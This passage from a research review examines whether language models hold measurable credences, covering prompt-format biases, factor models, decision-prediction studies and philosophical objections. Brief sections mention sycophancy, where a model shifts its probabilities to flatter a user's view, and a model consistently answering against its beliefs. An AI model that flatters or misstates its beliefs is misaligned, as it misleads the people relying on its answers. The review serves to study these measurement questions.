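| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.54 | 0.82 | 12% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.64 | 0.88 | 15% |

Switching between equivalent prompts moved the answers by about half a step to a full step on a five-step scale. Larger models were more stable in the Llama and Qwen families but not in the other two. Probability assigned to responses outside the required format is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability, because Qwen3 14B almost always answered in that format and was still about as unstable as the others.

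Changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers most in almost all the models, while rewording the persona or the item usually had less effect. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. Some of the smallest models hardly responded to changes in certain parts of the prompt, but Schwager and colleagues attribute this to a failure to process those parts rather than to robustness.

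### The artifact share

To compare these effects with that of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculate how much of the total variation in the answers each part of the prompt explains by itself. The calculation resembles an analysis of variance, with squared Wasserstein distances in place of squared differences. The artifact share is then

artifact share = explained by the four other parts / (explained by the four other parts + explained by the persona)

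If the persona explained 20% of the variation, the instruction 12%, the symbols 10%, the item wording 5% and the persona wording 3%, the artifact share would be 30/50, or 60%. The formula leaves out the remaining 50% of the variation, which would come from combinations of parts, such as an instruction that matters only with certain symbols.

In the smallest models, the persona explained almost none of the variation in answers. Its contribution grew with model size, but some Big Five items still had an artifact share above 50% at 14 billion parameters. In most models, the typical Dark Triad item had an artifact share between 80% and 100%.

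The 50% threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the artifact share adds up the variation explained by four formatting features and compares it with the variation explained by the persona alone. If all five explained the same amount, the artifact share would be 80%. At 50%, the persona explains four times as much as the average formatting feature. Adding a fifth formatting feature would normally raise the share even if the model didn't change.

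The share also depends on how much the personas differ on the trait being measured. A description of someone's hobbies gives little reason to rate them high or low in psychopathy, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that thin personas could explain part of the result. Not all variants of a persona are equivalent, either. One version of the 28-year-old changes occasional procrastination over financial reviews into "the heavy weight of economic pressure". Such differences probably matter little overall, since persona wording had one of the smaller effects.

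The artifact share doesn't distinguish an intercept from a method factor, which is a more important limitation for factor models. In this invented example, two personas answer one question with two sets of symbols, and each entry is the average answer.

| Effect of the symbols | Persona A, numerals | Persona A, letters | Persona B, numerals | Persona B, letters | Artifact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
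| The same for both personas | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Opposite for the two personas | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0% |

In the first row, letters raise every answer by two steps, which makes format's share of the variation high. Persona B still scores one step above persona A with either set of symbols, so a separate intercept for each set would correct the shift. In the second row, format's share is zero even though changing the symbols reverses the order of the personas. A method factor would represent this interaction between persona and symbols, but the formula omits it.

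If the units are questionnaire items instead of personas, symbols that move every item equally can produce the same artifact share on each item as symbols that raise some items and lower others, because the share is based on distances, which have no direction. Telling the two effects apart would require the signed shift for each item.

The design also can't detect influences common to all 3,125 prompts. Schwager and colleagues never reversed the order of the answers, so a model's bias toward one end of the scale remains in every distribution they compare. Meyer and colleagues found this kind of bias to be dominant.

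### Questionnaire answers and credences

The 81–90% figure can't be applied to a single model's credences, because within one model the bias b is part of the intercept. Models could differ from one another mainly in how readily they agree, while each still distinguished sharply between propositions it accepts and those it rejects.

The forward–reverse test also works with propositions in place of models, and a statement and its negation in place of the two kinds of item. The researcher records the log-odds of "agree" for both in the same layout and calculates the covariance across propositions. The general factor enters the two answers with opposite signs, while biases towards a position, a letter or agreement enter with the same sign. With the variances from the eight-template example, the covariance is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.10. Since the total variance is 1, the formula gives a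 bias share of 45%, close to the true share of 44% (0.40 out of 0.90, excluding unique variance).

Content would probably explain more of the variance in answers about facts than in answers about personality. A researcher can make the general variance large by choosing factual propositions that range from obviously false to obviously true, whereas the general variance in personality may be small because tuned models may have similar personalities. Geography questions can also be answered without settling whether a model has feelings. But if the model gave every proposition close to even odds, the general variance would be small, and bias could account for as large a share of the variance as it does in the questionnaires.

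Schwager and colleagues' design is closer to that of a study of credences, because one model gives all the answers. But the size of their effects is a poor guide to what such a study would find. Their models are small and answered without reasoning, and a question about how talkative an invented person is has no correct answer for training to reinforce. Long reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of option order on accuracy in the two large models described earlier, although that doesn't show it would remove the effect of instructions or symbols.

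Their ranking of the prompt's parts is more useful. If it holds for factual questions, a researcher who can test only a few templates should vary the instruction and the option symbols before rewording the proposition. The templates should also include negated statements and reversed option lists, because rewording the proposition or changing the symbols would not reveal a preference for agreeing or for one end of the list.

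## Does one latent belief predict a model's answers across prompts?

Smolin and Wilder ran the most direct test so far of whether one number per case underlies a language model's judgements and decisions. They inferred a latent credence from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, and the predictions were accurate for the most capable models. But their prompts include neither the reversed lists nor the negated statements recommended above, so the study is better evidence for a shared dimension than against formatting factors.

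### Sixteen outputs per case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: given a patient's profile from a US health survey, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Werewolf: given the transcript of a game between language models with hidden roles, is a particular player a werewolf?
- Forecasting: given the materials of a social science experiment, was the average outcome higher under Condition A than under Condition B?

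Three of the sixteen outputs per case report how likely the event is, and the other thirteen are decisions. Here is the kidney version.

| Output | Number of prompts | What the model must give |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical report | 1 | A probability between 0 and 1 |
| Rating | 1 | One of five steps from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely" |
| Range | 1 | One of five probability ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
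| Threshold decisions | 4 | Whether to screen, if the rule is to screen at 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Cost decisions | 4 | Whether to screen, if a missed case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a needless screening |
| Bets | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise |

The last three rows imply the same cutoff. A bet that wins r points with probability p and loses one point otherwise is worth rp − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins 4 points is therefore worth taking when p exceeds 20%, the same cutoff as a 20% threshold or a fourfold cost.

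### The equations

Each case has a latent credence z between 0 and 1. The numerical report follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on that range:

report ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

Its mean is z, and φ controls how closely the reports cluster around it. With z = 0.30 and φ = 20, for example, the reports average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. This equation supplies the outside anchor that factor analysis lacks. The yes-or-no decisions follow the equation given earlier, with the log-odds of acting equal to α_j + β_j logit(z) and β_j above zero. For the rating and the range, whose answers k run from 1 to 5, the equation is

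logit Pr(answer ≤ k) = τ_jk − β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0

so that a higher credence makes low answers less likely. This is the one-factor model from the beginning, with logit(z) as the factor, β_j as the loading, α_j or the cut-points τ_jk as the intercepts, and local independence between all sixteen outputs.

The restrictions matter because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if the functions linking it to the outputs were flexible enough. They take the restrictions from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which derives two conditions for an agent that approximately maximises expected utility. The agent must act more readily as its credence rises, and the credence must contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses to decide.

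### Predicting decisions from reports, and reports from decisions

Smolin and Wilder fitted the model separately to each of the 27 combinations of language model and domain. They used about 64% of the cases to estimate the parameters and 16% to decide when to stop fitting. For each case in the remaining 20%, they inferred z from the three reports alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions alone and predicted the reports.

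The predictions were scored with the concordance index and R². The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions rank correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain.

For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² about 60% to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed a general ranking of capability. The probability of acting rose slowly with z in weak models, with a lot of noise, but was close to a step function in strong models, which declined below some credence and acted above it.

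For the best models, the numerical report alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder obtained from all the other outputs combined.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for open-weight models. Stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and probes of internal activations didn't behave like interchangeable measures of one quantity. Agreement among repeated answers separated cases about twice as well as stated confidence did. The two studies can both be right, since one credence could underlie several signals with very different amounts of noise. But stated confidence also changed with the format of the request, which is a concern for any study whose scale depends on one numerical prompt.

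### New framings and new domains

In the main test, the fitted model has already learned from other cases how the language model answers each prompt. A harder test removes that help. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate intercepts and loadings with one pair for all the threshold decisions, cost decisions and bets:

logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)]

where τ_j is now the tipping point that the instructions imply. Suppose α is 0, β is 3 and z is 0.25. The model should then act 70% of the time when the tipping point is 20%, and 23% of the time when it is 33.3%, whether the prompt describes a threshold, a cost or a bet.

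They fitted this equation to two of the three framings and predicted the third. They then held out a domain instead, and finally a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the area under the ROC curve (the concordance index for yes-or-no answers) stayed close to 1, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. R² was lower when they inferred z from the reports and Werewolf was the new domain. Less capable models lost much more accuracy in all these tests, which makes sense if each framing has its own tipping point in those models.

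This is the study's best evidence for a dimension that doesn't depend on one kind of question. Accepting a bet about a patient's kidneys and voting to eliminate a player have little in common except that both should depend on a probability and both questions use the same layout.

### Option A always means "act"

In Smolin and Wilder's published kidney, Werewolf and forecasting prompts, the decision that treats the event as true is always option A and listed first. In the kidney and Werewolf prompts, option A is to screen the patient, vote to eliminate the player, or accept the bet. In the forecasting prompts, it is to prioritize an experiment on Condition A or accept the bet that Condition A will have the higher average.

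The rating and the range list their options in the opposite order, from the lowest probability at A to the highest at E. The numerical report has no options.

In terms of the eight-template example, the position and label signs are +1 for all thirteen decisions, zero for the numerical report, and roughly −1 for the rating and the range. Suppose the variances are the same as in that example (0.50 for the general factor, 0.15 for position, 0.10 for label and 0.15 for agreement), and that agreement pulls every answer towards the event that the prompt names. The covariances are then:

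| Pair of outputs | Calculation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15 | 0.90 |
| A decision and the numerical report | 0.50 + 0.15 | 0.65 |
| A decision and the rating or range | 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.15 | 0.40 |

A shared preference for option A would inflate accuracy if some decisions were used to predict others. It doesn't inflate accuracy when reports are used to predict decisions, because the preference is absent from the numerical report and lowers accuracy for the other two reports. If the decisions shared only position and label pulls, the reports would predict them no better than chance. The capable models reach a concordance of 0.8 or more, so their decisions must have something else in common.

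The success of the numerical report also limits how large these pulls can be. If they varied from case to case as much as in the table, the decisions should predict one another clearly better than the number predicts them, and the number should fall well short of the full set of outputs. It nearly matched the full set in the best models. (The comparison is rough, because yes-or-no decisions are coarse measures.)

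A tendency to agree with whatever the prompt suggests could raise all sixteen outputs, because every prompt asks about the same event in the same direction. None asks how likely the patient is to be free of kidney disease, or offers a bet that pays if the player is innocent. If the strength of this tendency differed between cases, it would become part of z. In the table, it raises the covariance between a decision and the numerical report from 0.50 to 0.65.

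In the forecasting domain, the name "Condition A" contains the favoured letter, and the prompt describes that condition first. A preference for the condition with that name or position would affect the reports as well as the decisions. Swapping the names and order of the two conditions would reveal such a preference, and would also reverse the question.

### Biases that the fitted intercepts absorb

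All of this concerns pulls that vary between cases. A constant preference for option A goes into the intercept, so it can't reduce the accuracy of the main predictions. If a model with a loading of 2 should act at probabilities above 20%, a constant pull of 1 in log-odds towards A would make it act above 13% instead, and the fitted equation would predict its behaviour just as well.

The transfer tests are stricter because the intercept has to work for prompts outside the training data. But those prompts also list "act" as option A, so a constant preference for A would carry over perfectly from bets to thresholds, or from patients to players. Bets and thresholds are worded differently but have the same option list. Moving "act" to option B would test for a preference for A.

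Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder plot, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had inferred tipping points closest to the instructed ones, so any constant bias in its answers is probably small compared with the effect of credence.

The decisions also cover only part of the credence scale. The twelve with stated odds have tipping points between 5% and 33.3%, so a model that follows its instructions gives the same twelve answers at a credence of 0.50 as at 0.95. Only the plain decision could distinguish those two credences. This gap matters most in Werewolf, where 48% of the targets in the test cases were werewolves.

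### A second dimension

Smolin and Wilder also fitted a model with two latent variables. The numerical report depended only on the first, while the other fifteen outputs depended on both and could have positive or negative loadings on the second. This model resembles the bifactor-(S−1) model, with the numerical report as the reference format. It could naturally represent a position pull as the second variable, with positive loadings on the decisions and negative loadings on the rating and the range.

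Adding a second dimension barely changed predictive performance across the 27 combinations. Allowing a nonlinear relationship between z and the log-odds of the outputs made no difference.

This comparison is a less sensitive test for method factors than it sounds, because each output was predicted from the other fifteen. When the target is a decision, those fifteen include twelve other decisions with the same layout. A single latent variable can then track what all thirteen decisions share, just as the fitted factor tracked the six copies in the earlier example. Anchoring the scale to the numerical report doesn't prevent this.

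With the variances from the table, a unique variance of 0.10 and all answers treated as continuous, the second dimension would raise the concordance for the rating from about 0.64 to 0.86. It would hardly change the concordance for any decision, so the average over all sixteen outputs would rise by only about 0.03. A difference of that size would probably have been noticeable over 27 fits if it occurred in every model, but in one or two models it could easily be mistaken for noise. Holding out all the decisions at once would compare the one- and two-dimensional models better, because the second dimension could then improve the predictions for every decision.

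Yamin and colleagues found, in four medical settings, that a model's action helped predict the patient's condition even when its reported probability was already known, though only slightly for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder repeated this check with their inferred credence, z, and found that the actions of capable models added little. The check helps test whether z omits information the model has about the case. It can't detect formatting bias, because a pull towards option A normally carries no information about the patient's condition.

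### Reasoning before every answer

Every prompt in the study included an instruction to reason before answering. The same kind of instruction reduced the effect of option order in most models in the multiple-choice results described earlier. The high concordance therefore applies to answers that follow written reasoning, and one-word answers from the same models might show more formatting bias.

For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then collected five numerical reports after each piece. About half the variation between reports on the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In the main data each output has its own reasoning, so these differences fall into the factor model's unique variance. Reusing one piece of reasoning for all the templates would save money and make the answers more consistent, but the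 general factor would then include the effects of that particular text.

Reasoning doesn't remove every bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers to twenty moral dilemmas from ten models in 23 configurations. One part of the experiment has the same structure as the eight templates. In it, Huang asks whether the model approves or opposes a course of action, and independently swaps the order of the options and the letters A and B. This gives separate estimates of position bias, label bias and agreement bias, which Huang calls verdict attachment and which is a preference for the affirmative answer whatever it affirms.

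GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the nine models in the credence study, had the largest agreement bias in the experiment. With reasoning switched off, it endorsed a course 42 percentage points more often when doing so meant answering in the affirmative. The gap fell to 32 and then 22 points as Huang requested more reasoning. An ordinary test with "yes" and "no" as the options showed almost no bias in this model, probably because a bias against the word "yes" offset the bias towards the affirmative verdict. Such a test measures only the sum of the two biases, because "yes" always carries the affirmative verdict.

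Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, and Huang found that the biases were largest where a model was nearly undecided. The same model may therefore be less affected when it judges a patient's risk. Even so, the credence study can't detect this bias in a model it tested.

Capability may also reduce the effect of order. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers on a law school entrance test, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. About as many of the small models' answers became right as became wrong, so the paper attributes the changes to randomness. But a position bias would produce the same balance, because a random shuffle moves the correct answer towards the favoured position about as often as away from it. The low rates for frontier models are more informative, although certainty can hide a bias, as noted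 earlier.

### Discarded cases

Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if a program could read all sixteen answers. This removed less than 5% of the cases in 24 of the 27 combinations. In the other three, they kept 63.0% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B in Werewolf, 79.8% for Llama 3.1 70B in forecasting, and 81.4% for Gemma 3 4B in Werewolf.

With a rule this strict, a failure rate of 3% per answer would discard over a third of the cases if failures were independent. They probably aren't, because long or confusing transcripts may produce both unreadable and inconsistent answers. Discarding those cases would then make the model look more coherent than it is.

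This exclusion can't explain the main result, because the models with high scores lost almost no data. If anything, it inflates the scores of Llama and the smallest Gemma and understates the gap between weak and strong models. It was also avoidable, since the likelihood is a product over outputs and a missing output can be left out.

### A format effect that changes who is selected

None of this establishes whether formatting biases vary between cases in the way a method factor requires. The clearest evidence that some do comes from another medical task. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) used 880 raters to score 189 interviews and compared the scores with the participants' own answers to a depression questionnaire. Each rater combined one of 11 open models with a wording, a view of the conversation, an answer format and a scoring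 rule.

Most of the main results concern differences between models. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. But the experiment also tested single changes within one model, including reversing the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all".

Reversing the letters changed the share of participants that a model flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, which a constant bias could cause. Lin then made every rater flag the same number of people, which removes any uniform shift in the total score. Reversing the letters still changed the decision for 21% of participants, while asking the model to answer as a psychiatrist changed it for only 8%.

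So the letters affected who was selected as well as how many. Two other possible explanations weaken the case for a method factor. Scores from reversed letters were less accurate, so part of the change may be extra noise or a lower loading. The total is also a sum of eight symptom ratings, each with a floor and a ceiling, so a constant shift in log-odds could reorder people whose ratings lie at different distances from those limits. A 21% change seems large for these two explanations alone, but the published comparison doesn't separate them from a bias that differs between participants.

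### No direct bifactor test so far

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to fit explicit position, label, agreement and style factors to one language model's answers about many propositions under many templates, though several come close. Such a study could exist under another name, because researchers studying the reliability of language model judges ask similar questions in different terms.

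Huang crosses the right features but estimates one constant bias per feature for each configuration. Each comparison has at most eighteen dilemmas, probably too few to measure how the biases vary between dilemmas. The experiment offers some support for a general dimension, though that dimension is a moral stance rather than a credence. Across dilemmas, models' stances in free text, as transcribed by another model, had a median correlation of 0.87 with their numerical ratings, and the same with their yes-or-no answers after the biases had been balanced out.

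*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) correctly treats variants of a judging prompt as the indicators and the judged texts as the units. It gives each variant its own loading and thresholds, and assumes one latent quality behind them all. But the variants deliberately differ only in typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, so the latent quality would include the effect of any format they all share.

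*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design for measuring how much the phrasing of the scoring instruction matters. It tests the design on simulated data with 210 units and three phrasings, but does not apply it to a real judge.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses 37 language models as simulated survey respondents. On all four questionnaires, the general factor's explained common variance is 0.08 to 0.12 higher for the models than for real people. Based on the response logs, one reason is that a model that picks a point on the scale early tends to reuse it for items with similar wording. The study doesn't model this habit as a factor, but it is an example of a method effect that makes answers look more one-dimensional than they are.

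The remaining candidates analyse differences between models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gives each model one set of parameters, shared across all questions, for the list positions it prefers. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) splits the variance in preferences into parts due to the model, the measuring instrument and the combination of the two. The bifactor model in *AI Cartography*, described earlier, belongs to this group too.

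The missing study wouldn't need to be large. It could ask one of the kidney decisions in eight versions, crossing option order, option letters and the direction of the question. For 500 patients, that would take 4,000 answers per model, half the 8,000 that Smolin and Wilder collected per model in that domain. A single yes-or-no answer gives little information about one patient, so a careful researcher would repeat each prompt several times or record the probabilities of the two options.

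## Would a surviving general factor be a credence?

Suppose a researcher ran the missing study and found a strong general factor that predicted answers in new formats. The model's answers about a proposition would then share something besides position, label, agreement and style. That shared element could be a credence, but it could also be how familiar the wording is, which answer was rewarded in training, or whether the proposition is true.

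### Familiar wording, reward and truth

True sentences are probably more common in text than their false counterparts, so a model might affirm whatever resembles its training data. The balanced set removes only part of this influence. Suppose familiarity alone gives the model log-odds of 1.2 for agreeing that Rome is further north than Tashkent, and 0.4 for agreeing with the reverse. Half the sum, 0.8, goes into the agreement factor, and half the difference, 0.4, into the general factor, where it looks like a mild belief that Rome is further north.

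The balanced set does not control for the effect of reward. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and raters reward what they believe to be true. This pressure applies to the content of an answer, so it favours the same side in all eight templates.

When the propositions are easy, a general factor may reflect whether they are true rather than how strongly the model believes them. Suppose half are true, with log-odds around 4, and half are false, with log-odds around −4, and the variance within each half is 1. The difference between true and false then accounts for 16 of the total variance of 17, or 94%. A factor that captured only this difference could pass every statistical test described so far and still contain almost no information about degrees of belief. The remedy is to analyse the true and false propositions separately and to include many that the model gets wrong.

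The readings make different predictions for some propositions:

| Proposition | Credence | Familiar wording | Reward | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular misconception that the model has good grounds to reject | Low | High | High, if raters share it | Low |
| A false claim about invented people that misleading records in the prompt support | High | Near even odds | High, if raters go by the records | Low |
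| A true, well-supported claim, after the user rejects it | Falls a little | No change | Falls a lot, if raters like agreement | No change |

Reward is the hardest alternative to rule out, because its predictions depend on what the raters rewarded. If they rewarded only accuracy, reward would predict much the same answers as credence.

Two recent methods could help test whether a surviving general factor is a credence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) scores whether a model that gets a fact right also gets neighbouring facts right. A model that only recognises a sentence might affirm that Rome is further north than Tashkent and then misplace both cities on a map. *BASIL* (2025) studies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It asks a model for its probabilities before and after new information, then compares the later probabilities with those that Bayes' rule implies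 given the earlier ones.

Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.40, then receives evidence that it rates as twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule gives an updated probability of 0.57. If the user also favours the claim and the model answers 0.80, that would suggest flattery, unless there is reason to treat the user's opinion as further evidence.

### Tokens and propositions

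A factor that passed these tests would still face philosophical objections. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean literally that the models have a state that helps to cause their behaviour, as a person's confidence does. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that such states exist, and doubt that current methods would measure them.

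Their main objection to using output probabilities is that a model assigns them to tokens, the words and word fragments that might come next, whereas a credence is about a proposition. Some principle has to connect the two, and they reject three candidates. Suppose that after "Is Rome further north than Tashkent?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and everything else 0.08.

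| Definition of credence | Value | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | It ignores other ways to affirm |
| Probability of all affirmations | 0.60 | Affirmations and denials add up to 0.80 instead of 1 |
| Affirmations divided by affirmations and denials | 0.75 | It ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition |

Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of the word "Probably" with the degree of confidence that the word expresses.

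Keeling and Street add that equivalent questions produce different probabilities, so any such principle arbitrarily favours one wording. Method factors address this objection well, because no single wording defines the general factor and the researcher can estimate how much each formatting feature contributes. Keeling and Street consider a similar remedy in a footnote, but say we would need an independent reason to believe that the result reflects the model's credence. Factor analysis doesn't provide that reason, because it shows only that the answers have variance in common.

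Another of their concerns is temperature, a setting that makes sampled answers more or less varied and that users can choose freely. This is a smaller problem for a factor model than for other methods. Temperature divides the log-odds between two tokens by the same number for every proposition, so at a temperature of 2, log-odds of 2.0 and 1.0 become 1.0 and 0.5. The order and relative spacing of the propositions stay the same, and factor analysis recovers nothing more than those anyway. (This applies to one-token answers without prior reasoning. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens do more damage, because they can turn a small probability into zero.)

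The gap between tokens and propositions also matters in practice. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly but fail to use the same information in its next-token probabilities. A general factor estimated from explicit answers might therefore not apply to text the model writes when it isn't answering a question.

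### A definition from assent and dissent

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defends a definition close to the third one in the table. For the question "Is it the case that p?", it divides the probability of assent by the probability of either assent or dissent, including replies of several words.

They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p". They think such a reply combines assent with a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and that whether the comment matches the credence should be tested rather than built into the definition. That is a good reason to leave out "I am quite sure", but a weaker one to leave out "Probably". If a model answered "Probably" 90% of the time and split the rest equally between "Yes" and "No", its credence under their definition would be 0.50.

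The definition also relies on a single template, so it counts formatting biases as credence. If a proposition has a general factor of 1.0 and the language model has a bias of 0.5 towards agreeing, the model assents to the proposition with log-odds of 1.5 and to its negation with log-odds of −0.5. These are probabilities of 0.82 and 0.38. Hofweber and colleagues would treat them as the model's credences and count their sum of 1.20 against the model's rationality. The bifactor model instead attributes to the language model credences of 0.73 and 0.27 and a separate bias towards agreeing.

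The second description is more charitable, but it makes the two credences add up to 1 by construction. A researcher who uses a balanced set therefore can't cite that sum as evidence that the model's credences are coherent, and has to test them against other laws of probability.

Hofweber and colleagues also ask when a model ought to be coherent. A belief is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are not defective if they match the text, even if the text is false, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs. Training for truthfulness can give a model beliefs, and it also makes incoherence a fault. A model that gives a credence of 0.6 to both a statement and its negation has a total squared error of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Giving 0.5 to both would lower the error to 0.50 in either case.

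On this account, two models could produce identical factors but only one would have credences, because developers trained them differently. Method factors can't distinguish the two models, since they describe only the answers. They can't detect lying either, since a model that consistently answered against its beliefs would still have a strong general factor. Hofweber and colleagues restrict their definition to "revealed belief".

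### Is predictive success enough?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that each has limitations when applied alone.

Testing a factor's loadings on different topics, as described earlier, is a reasonable check of uniformity. Use is much harder to establish, because it requires the model's own computation to rely on the representation. A researcher calculates the general factor from finished answers, and it could summarize them well without corresponding to anything that produced them.

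Interpretationists, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it reliably predicts and makes sense of what it does, and that there is no further question about a hidden inner state. On this view, accurately predicting a model's decisions from a latent credence would be nearly enough to show that the model has that credence. Smolin and Wilder come close to this view. They suggest that even less capable models "can be usefully described as having degrees of belief", although a model may not hold these beliefs directly as probabilities.

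Keeling and Street would disagree, because a quantity derived from a model's choices need not cause those choices. But even for interpretationists, a factor that predicts well isn't necessarily a credence. If reading the factor as familiarity or reward predicted the model's bets equally well, interpretationists would have no reason to prefer the credence reading, so they also need cases where the readings predict different bets.

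### The law of total probability

Probability coherence is one such case, since a familiarity score doesn't have to obey the laws of probability. It can't decide the matter alone, because a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent. Yamin and colleagues make this point and note that people often do so. But the more closely a model's answers follow the laws of probability when nothing in the prompt forces them to, the less plausible an explanation based on wording becomes.

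Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

The probability of an event X must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible situation z, weighted by how likely each situation is. In one example, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

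Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He calculated the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the one implied by the other answers. Some items state every probability, while others use only phrases such as "almost always". The hardest items adapt claims that combine several facts, replacing the real names with invented ones so that models can't answer from memory.

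He also asked some questions in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that") to separate gaps that persist across wordings from those that depend on the wording.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
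| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives large gaps more weight. It is reliably above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The estimate for Opus is zero, but its interval reaches 0.14.

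The two most coherent models were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that familiar wording doesn't explain their answers, at least for the items with invented names. But part of the coherence comes from arithmetic. When the prompt stated every probability, all the models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler items, and a model can achieve that by calculating each answer afresh, without holding any stable belief.

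The items described in words are a better test. On the combined claims with invented names, the average gap rose to 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Opus, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

The persistent gaps mostly differed from item to item. In every model except GLM, a lean shared by all items accounted for at most a sixth of the persistent part (in squared terms), so a fixed correction would remove little of it.

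However, a persistent gap needn't come from incoherent credences. Potash's three wordings are near-copies that all request a number between 0 and 1, so they share any distortion that this format causes. Suppose a model has exactly the right credences about the textile plant but halves their log-odds whenever it states a number. Its stated probability of the plant's closure would be 0.40, while its other answers would imply 0.37. This gap of 0.12 in log-odds, as large as Opus's average, would persist under all three wordings. Asking for the same quantities through bets or ratings would help distinguish the two explanations.

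Potash also found that larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Reasoning length made no detectable difference to a model's coherence across wordings of the same question.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether models' answers followed many laws of probability at once. For each stock, they asked 15 models how likely the next daily return was to fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, using a separate session for each question. They then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. A combination of bets that guarantees a profit is known as a Dutch book.

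One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges, but 0.8167 to the combined range, which should have had 0.7833. Spreading the discrepancy of 0.0334 over three bets gives a guaranteed profit of 0.011 per unit staked. This is also the smallest adjustment that would make the answers consistent, provided every answer can move by that much. The averages can therefore be read as errors in probability. They ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. An error of 0.002 is negligible for most purposes, but 0.199 means that some answers had to move by about 20 percentage points.

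In their experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, adding an irrelevant note from the user could make the answers about ten times as incoherent. The notes that increased incoherence most expressed optimism about the stock or said that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", which fits the reward reading. But mentioning a phone battery at 70% also increased incoherence, and it is hard to see why training would reward a model for taking the battery into account. Averaging repeated answers did little to reduce incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

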